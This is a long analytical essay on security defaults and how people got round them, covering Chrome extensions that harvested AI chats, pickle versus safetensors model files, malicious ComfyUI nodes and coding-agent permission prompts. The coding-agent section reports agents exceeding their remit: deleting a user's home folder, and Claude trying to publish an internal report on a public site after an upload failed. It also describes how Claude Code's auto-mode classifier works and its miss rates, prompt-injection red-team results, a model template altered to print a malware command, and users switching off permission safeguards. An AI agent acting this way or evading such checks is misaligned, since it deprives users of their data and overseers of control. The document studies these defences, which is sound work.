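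Manifest V3, Chrome's newer system for extensions, changed how ad blockers work. Under the old system, an ad blocker could use its own code to examine each request a page made and decide whether to let it through. Under Manifest V3, it gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome does the blocking. Raymond Hill, the developer of the ad blocker uBlock Origin, objected that such a list could not do everything uBlock Origin did, partly because Google limited its length. Other critics pointed out that Google makes most of its money from advertising.

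Google replied that the new method was faster and that an ad blocker would no longer need to see every request. It also raised the limit on the number of rules. Hill released a reduced version, uBlock Origin Lite, for the new system, and Mozilla kept the old method in Firefox.

The privacy argument is sound for a blocker that uses only the list. It is weaker for extensions in general, because Manifest V3 still lets them read every page if the user grants that permission.

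### What still gets through the store

Once Google had made its store the main source of extensions, users' safety depended heavily on the company's checks. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) reports that Google's system detected 9,523 malicious extensions over three years, nearly 10 percent of all those submitted. Google removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. Fewer than 100 escaped immediate detection, but those infected more than 50 million users.

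Later studies by outside researchers were less favorable. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) used historical data to study extensions that contained malware, broke the store's rules or had known vulnerabilities. They found that these extensions stayed in the store for years and affected almost 350 million users. AdGuard's *Google is failing miserably at weeding out bad extensions, new research indicates* breaks down that total as 280 million users for malware, 63.3 million for rule violations and 2.9 million for vulnerabilities. AdGuard sells an ad blocker and has its own dispute with Google, but the figures come from the researchers.

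In *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez (2024) found that 86 percent of the extensions that broke the store's rules closely resembled ones the store had already vetted. These extensions took months or even years to disappear. Antivirus programs would not have helped much, since they recognized only 1 percent of the extensions the store had classified as malware.

Google's figure of 25 minutes applies only to the half of the malware that it caught fastest, so other malicious extensions could still last months or years. A few popular ones that survive can reach more people than thousands that Google removes immediately. The figures also cover different periods, so the store's checks may have become worse, or attackers better.

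*Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes how attackers use interest in generative AI to attract users, and draws on a collection of 341 known malicious extensions. According to the paper, a typical user has 8 to 12 extensions, so even a careful person has to trust several developers.

### An update that collected AI chats

Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension for hiding a user's internet address, had more than six million users on Chrome and an average rating of 4.7 out of 5. On July 9, 2025, an update began collecting by default what users typed into AI chatbots and what the chatbots answered, according to TechRadar's *This Google Chrome extension has been silently stealing every AI prompt*.

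The security company Koi discovered this by examining the extension's code and published its findings in December. The extension had a feature that warned people when they were about to share something sensitive, such as an email address, with a chatbot. Separate code sent the whole conversation to the developer's servers whether the feature was on or off. Koi reported that the data then went to advertisers through a data broker.

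The Decoder's *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats* reports that Koi found eight extensions, with more than eight million users in total, that collected conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and five other chatbots. They continued to do so when the VPN was off. Goodin (2025) reports in *Browser extensions with 8 million users collect extended AI conversations* that seven of the eight had "Featured" badges, which Google and Microsoft give to extensions that meet their quality standards. All eight were still in the stores when Goodin checked.

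This case involved no stolen account, and the developer had technically disclosed the data collection. Malwarebytes argues in *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) that the collection was so far from what users expected that most would never knowingly have agreed to it. Mozilla complained in 2015 about companies that hid behind their license terms in much the same way.

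More caution at installation would not have protected most of these users. Before July 2025, someone who checked the reviews and the badge would have found a popular VPN with no sign of chat collection. The harmful version then arrived as an automatic update. There is also little evidence that people have become more cautious since the Android studies, although nobody appears to have repeated those studies with browser extensions.

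Developers changed their practices mainly when they had no choice. Few script authors adopted Google's safer address pattern while it was optional, but Chrome extension developers moved to the store and Firefox extension developers submitted their code for signing because their extensions would otherwise have stopped working.

The biggest change was that unwanted extensions became much harder to install silently, and the fall in help requests suggests that this spared many users trouble. But the same rules made established extensions in the store more valuable to attackers, because a single update to a trusted extension can now reach millions of people who have already agreed to its permissions.

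## Image-generation hobbyists: replacing a file format that could run code

Stable Diffusion, an image generator, became available for anyone to download in August 2022. Within about seven months, the hobbyists who traded models for it had largely moved to a safer file format. Nobody had the power to change their habits the way Google and Mozilla could change developers' habits by controlling what their browsers would run.

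Hobbyists ran Stable Diffusion on their own computers. Some trained it further, for example on one style of drawing, or merged several versions into a new one. They posted the result as a file of two gigabytes or more, usually ending in ".ckpt". Strangers downloaded it, often without knowing who had made it.

### Why opening a model could run a program

A model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers learned in training. PyTorch, the programming library behind Stable Diffusion, saved them with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects in a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out when it opens the file.

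*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how an attacker can exploit the file format. One instruction fetches a function by name, and another calls it with whatever input the file supplies. Ordinary models use these instructions to rebuild their data, but a malicious model can use them to fetch the function that runs system commands and give it a command to download a virus. The command runs before the user has made any pictures, and the rest of the model can still load normally.

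Programmers had long known that these files could run code. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings back to 2011. The hobbyists' explanation, in *A guide on safetensors and how to convert .ckpt models to .safetensors*, is that researchers had meant such files for their own labs and never expected them to circulate so widely.

### What safetensors leaves out

Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest site for sharing models, released a replacement called safetensors in September 2022. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, describe its layout. A program opens a safetensors file in three steps:

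1. It reads the first eight bytes, which give the length of a header.
2. It reads the header, a text description of each block of numbers, including its name and the type of number.
3. It copies the numbers into memory.

None of these steps fetches or calls a function, so if an attacker hides a command among the numbers, the program loads it as more numbers.

Other risks remain. The program that reads the file could have a flaw. Safetensors also doesn't check what the numbers do, so someone who has tampered with a model to make it misbehave can still save it in the safe format. And the file doesn't contain the model's structure, so the user has to trust separate code to turn the numbers into a picture.

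Converting an old file is also risky, because the converter has to open it first. According to Casey and colleagues, the security company HiddenLayer showed in February 2024 that an attacker could hijack Hugging Face's own online converter, which loaded old models in the usual unsafe way.

### How the hobbyists switched

Many hobbyists used a free Stable Diffusion interface made by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111. Its checker refused pickle files that contained unexpected instructions, but the error message named the option that turned the checker off. A volunteer then added support for the new format, and Patton, in *Label and load SD .safetensors model files*, described its purpose as loading models safely without pickle.

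The hobbyists' guide appeared on November 29, 2022, and has had more than 78,000 views. It explains how to convert a model from inside the interface and says the images will be identical. People could keep old-format models on their own computers, but they were expected to convert any they shared. The guide ends by telling readers to stop uploading the old files and "get with the times gramps." In Bicchieri's terms, the expectation to convert shared models was normative, and the guide made it easy to meet.

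When last edited, in March 2023, the guide called safetensors the standard for Stable Diffusion models of all kinds. This is an advocate's description rather than a count, but the practice of at least one sharing site agrees with it. Arc en Ciel, which hosts image models, blocks old-style files from normal download, so all the model files it offers that way use other formats. Because the site requires this, it is little evidence of what users would choose on their own.

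The change had already begun when Hugging Face commissioned a security audit with EleutherAI, a research group, and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The auditors' report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), is dated May 3, 2023, nearly two months after the guide's last edit. Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023) lists the audit as two weeks of effort.

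EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They found that missing checks let a file be valid in two formats at once, and the developers fixed this. The audit probably mattered more to professional programmers than to hobbyists. Hugging Face used it to justify installing safetensors by default with its software library, and planned to save new models in the format by default a few months later.

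### Safety or speed?

Safetensors files also load faster. EleutherAI's announcement reports a speedup of around 100 times on a computer's main processor, but hobbyists usually run their models on a graphics card and noticed a much smaller gain. The guide describes loading as only slightly faster, and suggests settings for readers whose new files load more slowly than the old ones. A free converter made by a hobbyist, *Safe and Stable Ckpt2Safetensors Conversion Tool GUI*, also lists security as the main benefit and speed as a possible extra.

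Some users cared more about speed than safety. Casey and colleagues quote a developer who said precaution was not really the point of safetensors, because the files "are loaded much faster into WebUI."

Safety alone would probably have persuaded most image hobbyists to switch formats, because switching took so little effort. Uploaders selected a different format when saving, and downloaders picked the other file. If the new format had changed the images or made every model slow to load, the guide would have persuaded far fewer people. But this is a judgment based on what a few enthusiasts wrote, and nobody appears to have tested a safe format that didn't also load faster.

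### The rest of machine learning

People who published other kinds of models had both incentives, but most ignored offers to convert their files. Hugging Face's converter lets anyone request the conversion of a public model, then proposes the new file to the model's owner. Casey and colleagues found that 83.5 percent of these proposals were still open and that owners had accepted only 13.9 percent. Hugging Face's own staff had a 93 percent acceptance rate. Acceptance rose from 12.7 percent of proposals in 2023 to 30.6 percent in 2024.

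Some owners reasonably hesitated because they wanted to check that the converted file worked. A few reported that converted files crashed, failed to load or gave worse results.

The study also covered 1,032 older model repositories that were still active in 2024. Of the 418 changes that added safetensors files, 95.7 percent were accepted proposals from the converter. Of the repositories that switched, 98.7 percent also kept the old PyTorch file, so software that looked for that file could still load it.

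Two later studies measured how common pickle remained among popular models on Hugging Face:

| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories counted | 16,661, of any age, in March 2025 | 10,023, created between July 2025 and June 2026 |
| Monthly downloads | At least 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Share with pickle files | 44.9% | 9.3% |

The first study includes old models that people still download, while the second covers only new ones, so together they don't show that pickle use fell by four-fifths in a year. As with MongoDB's exposed servers, habits can improve quickly while the number of unsafe files or servers already in use hardly changes. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle files.

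The difference also explains how two conflicting descriptions can both be partly true. In 2025, Kellas and colleagues called pickle the de facto standard for exchanging models. In 2026, a supporter quoted in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* used the same phrase for safetensors.

Both studies group image models with language, speech and other models, so neither gives a separate figure for the Stable Diffusion community. Image hobbyists could switch to safetensors more easily because most of their files held weights for a few well-known designs. Many other models also store Python objects that safetensors can't hold.

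These extra objects also caused trouble for PyTorch's restricted loader, which opens pickle files but allows only a short list of approved functions. This loader is now the default. Kellas and colleagues tested the most popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 of 1,426 (15.4 percent) had at least one model that it would reject. Some software makers responded by turning it off for their users. The text-analysis library flair does this, so anyone who follows its instructions loads models without the protection and may not know it exists.

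### What scanners catch

Hugging Face scans the pickle files that people still share and displays the functions each one imports. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* nevertheless advises people to load models only from sources they trust.

The scans produce many false alarms. In the study by Qin and colleagues, about a third of the 8,859 files with a scan result carried the label "caution". In the same study, PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Users who see so many warnings about good files will probably start to ignore them, as Android users did with permission lists. Scanners miss real threats too. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three critical flaws that would have let malicious models get past PickleScan.

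Malicious models are rare, but they do exist. Kellas and colleagues report that researchers have found models on Hugging Face that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the computer, and that almost all malicious models use pickle. The security firm 8kSec mentions a group of them from early 2025 that used an unusual compression method to avoid the scanners.

Other formats can carry malware too. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The models used GGUF, a format for running language models at home that, like safetensors, is meant to hold only data. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows program at the end of the file, where it could not start by itself. A later version altered the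 template that prepares the user's messages, so that the model would print a command for unpacking the program. The attack then depended on someone running that command. The "victims" in the title are downloads, some of which may have been automated or never opened.

### ComfyUI's add-ons have to be code

ComfyUI is another popular interface for Stable Diffusion. Users connect boxes called nodes, each of which does one step of the work. Anyone can write "custom nodes", which are Python programs that run with the same access to the computer as ComfyUI itself. A user who accepts only safetensors files can therefore still run a stranger's code by installing a custom node.

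Safetensors could remove the code from image model files without losing anything, because a model can be stored as numbers alone. A new file format can't do the same for custom nodes, which are useful because they are code. Some nodes even supply the code that new models need and safetensors files leave out.

In June 2024, vpnMentor's *ComfyUI Users Targeted by Malicious Custom Node* confirmed that ComfyUI_LLMVISION, an add-on that was supposed to connect ComfyUI to chatbots, stole passwords stored in the browser. A user discovered the theft after noticing attempts to log in to their accounts, according to Hackread's *Malicious Node on ComfyUI Steals Data from Crypto, Browser Users*.

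404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub* reported that a group called NullBulge took credit and said AI art harmed the creative industry. The group did not exist, and 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* identifies the hacker as Ryan Mitchell Kramer, a 25-year-old from California.

One victim, a Disney employee, had downloaded the tool on a personal computer. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer*, Kramer found the employee's work passwords and used them to copy about 1.1 terabytes of confidential data from Disney's Slack channels. When the employee ignored his threats, Kramer published the data along with the employee's bank and medical information. At least two other people had also downloaded the malicious file. As in earlier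 cases, much of the harm fell on a party that had never used the tool, in this case Disney.

The next attack came through a component that other people's nodes relied on. In December, ComfyUI Wiki's *Mining Virus Found in ComfyUI Impact-Pack Plugin* (2024) warned about one of the most popular add-ons. The add-on's author had done nothing wrong, but two versions of Ultralytics, a package the add-on installs, contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer.

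*ComfyUI statement on the Ultralytics crypto miner situation* explains that the miner affected only Mac and Linux computers. ComfyUI's developer, Comfy Org, updated its installation tool, ComfyUI-Manager, to warn affected users and keep them on a safe version. It also planned to add a sandbox to its desktop program. One reader pointed out that the sandboxing system under consideration worked only on Windows 11, which the miner had not affected.

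### The registry and the "weak" setting

Comfy Org also set up an official registry of custom nodes, where it could scan nodes and ban harmful ones, much like a browser's extension store. *Launching ComfyUI Registry* says that more than 800 authors had already published there. But the Manager still offered a "nightly" version of each node, which came directly from the author's GitHub. One reader asked whether that made the nightly version less secure.

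Comfy Org's *ComfyUI 2025 Jan Security Update* (2025) announced stricter rules that barred nodes from running text as code, installing other packages while running or disguising their own code. Developers of existing nodes had three months to comply with the first rule and six months for the second. A reader objected that this would leave known risks available for months, and that Comfy Org should ban such nodes immediately and let their developers catch up. Greasemonkey's developers had chosen the faster route in 2005, though for a more urgent flaw.

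The rules make a node easier to review, but they don't limit what it can access. A node written in readable Python can still open the user's files and send them to a stranger.

Scanning did help in October 2025, when someone published two malicious node packs in the registry. According to Comfy Org's *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem*, an automated scanner flagged the packs, a maintainer confirmed the malware, and Comfy Org banned them four days after the first one appeared. People had downloaded the packs 790 times by then. A commenter reported that one of the banned packs still seemed to be available through the Manager.

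Users can also bypass the registry. By default, the Manager refuses to install unregistered nodes from a web address. ComfyUI Wiki's *Fixing ComfyUI Manager Security Level Error* tells readers who get the resulting error to change the security level from "normal" to "weak", then restore it right after installing the node. Readers who skip the last step keep the weak setting. The hosting company RunDiffusion (2025) also tells customers to choose "weak", saying that more nodes will then work. Some MongoDB guides had similarly told readers to override that software's safer default.

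The consequences are worse when a copy of ComfyUI is open to the internet. ComfyUI accepts only local connections by default, but people who rent a computer with a powerful graphics card often change this so they can use it from home. In spring 2026, Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* counted more than 1,000 exposed copies that did not require a password. Attackers were taking them over through custom nodes. If they found no vulnerable node, they installed one.

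Censys obtained a log from one round of these attacks, which listed 624 working copies of ComfyUI and 97 successful break-ins. Some of the 624 were probably decoys run by security researchers, so the success rate against real users is uncertain. In November 2026, 日本時事新聞's *画像生成AI「ComfyUI」の拡張機能に欠陥 認証なしで任意のコード実行のおそれ* (2026) reported a new flaw in an add-on called ComfyUI-Easy-Use that could let outsiders run code without logging in.

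The Manager's own protection had a similar weakness. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2422* (2026) explains that an attacker could remotely change the settings of exposed copies, including the security level. Version 3.38 fixed this and raised any level below "normal" to "normal" when it moved the old settings to a protected folder. The update therefore restored the safer setting for people who had lowered it while following a guide and forgotten to change it back, though they might lower it again to install a node that the Manager blocked.

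## Coding agents: from permission prompts to automatic approval

ComfyUI users lowered a security setting when it blocked an add-on they wanted. In coding agents, a protection interrupts users all day, which gives them a more constant reason to remove it. A coding agent is an AI program that writes software by editing files and running commands, often on the user's own computer. Three of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor.

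When Claude Code came out in February 2025, it asked the user by default for approval before running any command or changing any file. These permission prompts gave the user a chance to catch a mistake, such as a command that would delete the wrong folder, or an action that an attacker had planted through prompt injection. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the prompts also prevented users from starting a large task and walking away.

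Users could turn off all the permission prompts by starting the program with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option. This is called bypass mode, or YOLO mode.

### How skipping the prompts became ordinary

In June 2025 Peter Steinberger, the programmer who later created OpenClaw, published an account of two months in bypass mode. *Claude Code Experience* (2025) quotes the main passage. Anthropic's documentation reserved that mode for "Docker containers with no internet," sealed environments where a program can reach only what the user has put there. Steinberger reported "zero incidents" using it on an everyday Mac, with hourly backups and a full copy of the disk.

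The backups were a sensible precaution against deleted files, but they can't undo the theft of a password. Two months is also a short test. By the calculation used earlier for harm-free sessions, 60 days without an incident rule out a daily risk much above 5 percent, but not a risk of 1 percent, which would mean three or four incidents a year. In *Claude Code Is My Computer*, behnamoh's Hacker News thread about Steinberger's post, one commenter said the agent had already written and run a script that deleted their home folder. The commenter had turned the prompts off on purpose and had backups.

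The same month, the programmer Armin Ronacher recommended the option in a video talk and said it made him far more productive. Simon Willison shared the recommendation in *Agentic Coding* (2025), writing that he had not been "brave enough" to try the option but now planned to use it inside a Docker container.

That October, Willison spoke at a San Francisco meetup for Claude Code enthusiasts. He recounts in *Living dangerously with Claude* (2025) that the audience cheered the advice to always skip permissions but not the advice never to skip them.

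By the following summer, some users took the habit for granted. In Illuminated Computing's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026), a developer reports always using the option and adds, "I assume everyone does." In Bicchieri's terms, that assumption is an empirical expectation. The developer also restricts what the agent can reach, because their own account holds dozens of customers' passwords and keys.

Users also began to expect the option from other companies. In *True YOLO Mode*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the company's Antigravity coding tool asked for an equivalent of Claude Code's option, arguing that people who understand the risks should be free to take them. The user had already installed an add-on called "antigravity-auto-accept."

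### Sandboxes, credentials and false comfort

The main argument for bypass mode is that it changes what an agent is good for. Willison told the meetup that it felt like a completely different product. In one example, Claude Code spent 40 minutes getting a new text-recognition model to run on unfamiliar hardware while Willison had breakfast, and needed only three more instructions. A solo developer writes in *I ran Claude Code on the server in bypass mode* that they switched to the mode permanently, mostly on a server that runs the live product. For the first time, the developer finished tasks faster than new ones arrived, and noticed only tiny mistakes.

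Willison objects because of the risk of prompt injection. An agent is vulnerable when it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta." Willison recommends running the agent in a sandbox, preferably on someone else's computer. It is fairly easy to restrict the agent's access to files and harder to restrict its network access, but restricting network access stops an attacker from getting the data out.

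A sandbox protects the developer's machine but not the people who later use the software. In FromTheArchives' Hacker News thread *Living Dangerously with Claude*, matthewdgreen pointed out that an agent under an attacker's control could write harmful code, which the developer would publish with little review. This is a strong objection, but permission prompts would not solve the problem either if the developer approves code without reading it.

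In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, Jim Fisher, an engineer at the software company Granola, goes further and argues that prompts make people less safe. Fisher describes approving one harmless script after another until approval becomes automatic. Someone who relies on prompts probably has passwords on the machine that they wouldn't trust the agent with, and will eventually approve the wrong request. Fisher would give the agent its own accounts with limited rights, as a company does with a new employee, and let it run anything, because those limits hold even when nobody is paying attention.

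Fisher is right that limited accounts are more reliable than a tired reader, but the claim that bypass mode forces people to set up such accounts is weaker. Some people do: *Dangerously Skip Permissions* describes a separate user account for Claude that can't change files outside its own and shared folders. But bypass mode didn't stop Steinberger from running the agent on an everyday Mac, or the solo developer from running it on a live server.

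People who work on AI safety also disagreed about the habit, since some of them let coding agents run without restrictions. In January 2026, a critic from that community objected that this set a bad standard. The critic conceded that a user would probably be fine for now, but warned that if models improve every couple of months and users never revisit their settings, a much more capable agent ends up with access that seemed reasonable for a weak one. Users can also easily see the benefits of speed, but they don't see the risks until something goes wrong. The critic advised people to decide in advance how much damage an agent could do, and then to work as fast as they liked within that limit.

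Others replied that the likely result was a wrecked computer or leaked data, not a catastrophe for humanity. One complained that Claude Code asked for permission a hundred times an hour, too often for anyone to judge each request.

Willison, Fisher and the critic all want to limit what the agent can reach, but doing so takes work, and Willison did not always do it. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (July 2026), Willison admitted to still running Claude Code mostly in YOLO mode and feeling "incredibly guilty about it."

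### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic can see how people use Claude Code, so it has much better data on automatic approval than anyone had on router passwords. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

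Some of this increase may reflect people eventually changing a default that required approvals. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been keener on automation than other users from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

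The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this. The most common was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five most common reasons. Interrupting works well when an agent spends ten minutes going in the wrong direction, but a command that deletes a folder can finish before anyone reacts.

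Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives later figures. Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, up from the 93 percent the company published in March. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. As of June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered general-purpose tools such as Python, which can run almost any code, so they came close to turning the prompts off.

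Anthropic sees the 97 percent approval rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop reading them. But most requests are harmless, and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's better evidence is that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented before starting work, which shows that they do read some of what they're asked to approve. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, since people often reject a plan just because they want the work done differently.

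Independent surveys found that many users admit to being careless. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

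In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a much smaller study of 16 people, only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Both studies relied on self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues expect that people understate how careless they have become.

Careless approval can lead to lost files. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, of which 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42 percent of those, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. The loss was permanent in 40 percent of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home folder, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder.

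These reports show that some losses are permanent and that users can approve a command without understanding it. A prompt may show an ordinary command for building a program without any sign that the command will also read the user's private keys. The reports don't show how often accidents happen, since people are much more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a session without problems.

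### A classifier takes over the approvals

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second AI model does the checking. Staff began using it in January 2026, and the company released it to the public on March 24 as an optional preview.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how automatic approval works. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without a check, because users can review and undo such edits. Before most other actions, a model called a classifier allows or blocks the action based on whether it is dangerous and whether the user asked for it. If a user says "clean up old branches," for example, the classifier should block the agent from deleting shared copies of the code on a server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A separate check looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads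 and warns the agent about them.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode also suspends the broad rules that many users had written to avoid prompts.

In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt to publish and prompted the employee to decide what to do.

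On August 7, Anthropic announced that in a week auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. It also stopped charging those customers for the classifier's extra computing. On October 22, it announced that the same default would reach most of its Claude apps the following week, so the change now affects many people who have never written code. Large organizations get notice before the default changes for them.

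This default reached a different group from the one Anthropic first had in mind. In March the company said auto mode was for people who would otherwise skip permissions, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. It called the mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviewed every action. But the August change automatically moved people to auto mode if they had never chosen a mode, and they had been getting prompts until then. Anyone who had set bypass mode as their default kept it, although Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch.

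The new default therefore makes sense only if few people were reviewing prompts carefully. Anthropic argued that few were and ran an experiment to test this. It does not appear to have published a newer figure for bypass mode, so it is unclear how many bypass-mode users switched.

### Did people or the classifier catch more?

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

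The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands its classifier missed, so adding human review would have helped very little.

Approval fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, so even early on they approved more than four out of five. Many may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, or may not have understood the command.

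The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. People whose own files are at risk may read more closely. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss an obviously dangerous command, but 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how many such commands they would catch at work.

People did much better in a different experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones.

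These prompts described each action in plain language, and users should have refused more than a third of them. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. But the unrequested actions in Yan's study were also much milder than that command, and 30 of the 34 people in this group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The two percentages don't measure the same skill, though they suggest that people review better when prompts are few and readable.

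Yan also tested a model that let some actions through and sent the rest to the user. It sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, but participants still approved 46 percent of them. Filtering which actions need approval still leaves the final decision to a hurried user. Participants who wrote their own rules in advance did worse. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and let through about 60 percent of the unrequested actions. Anthropic's auto mode avoids this problem by usually blocking risky actions without asking.

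Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database.

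These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show which mode had more harmful sessions overall. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions, of which 63 were harmful, and 3,000 auto-mode sessions, of which 72 were harmful. The shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though auto mode had more harmful sessions. Anthropic would need to publish the real counts to rule this out. People also chose whether to use auto mode at that time, so those who did may have been doing different work from those who kept the prompts.

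An earlier test in March used actions that Claude had attempted at Anthropic. The company collected 52 cases in which the agent had overstepped and an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The classifier missed 17 percent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. It wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees.

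Auto mode's 17 percent miss rate and the 11 percent in the later experiment were measured on different sets of actions, so the difference doesn't show that the classifier improved. Better evidence comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that Anthropic hired to attack auto mode with artificial cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

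Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even in bypass mode without extra safeguards, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time. The models resisted almost all the attacks on their own, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier.

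In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Willison had predicted that coding agents would have their own Challenger disaster in 2026, referring to the accident that gave rise to the idea of normalized deviance, and hoped to be wrong. The announcement made Willison more determined to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems.

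### What other coding agents do by default

Other companies also reduced the number of prompts, but some relied more on sandboxes. OpenAI's documentation says that, by default, *Codex* works in a sandbox with no network access, usually limited to the current project, and the user decides whether it can go beyond those limits. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* immediately runs commands on an approved list, runs others in a sandbox where possible, and sends the rest to a classifier.

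| Agent | Default for actions that may be risky | Default sandbox for commands | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, since August 2026 | A classifier decides | Optional, as of spring 2026 | Anthropic; Zhong and colleagues |
| Cursor, as of June 2026 | A classifier decides on whatever can't run in the sandbox | On | Cursor |
| Codex, as of May 2026 | The user decides when the agent needs to leave the sandbox | On | OpenAI |
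| Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot, as of spring 2026 | The user approves changes to project files | Optional | Zhong and colleagues |
| OpenCode, as of spring 2026 | The agent edits project files freely and asks about files elsewhere | None | Zhong and colleagues |

A sandbox can remove many prompts without relying on anyone's judgment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent. But a sandbox also blocks some legitimate work, such as certain software tests. Agents then often ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests like these lead people to turn it off. A sandbox also can't protect the files the agent needs for its work.

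In April 2026, OpenAI added an optional reviewing model to Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a middle course between asking for approval often and never asking. With it, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often, and the reviewing model approves around 99 percent of the requests it receives. Claude Code users approved 97 percent of their requests, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that the reviewer is careless.

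Willison's advice to skip the prompts only inside a sandbox has also become a product default. When someone starts Cursor in a Docker sandbox, it runs without approval prompts unless they change the setting.

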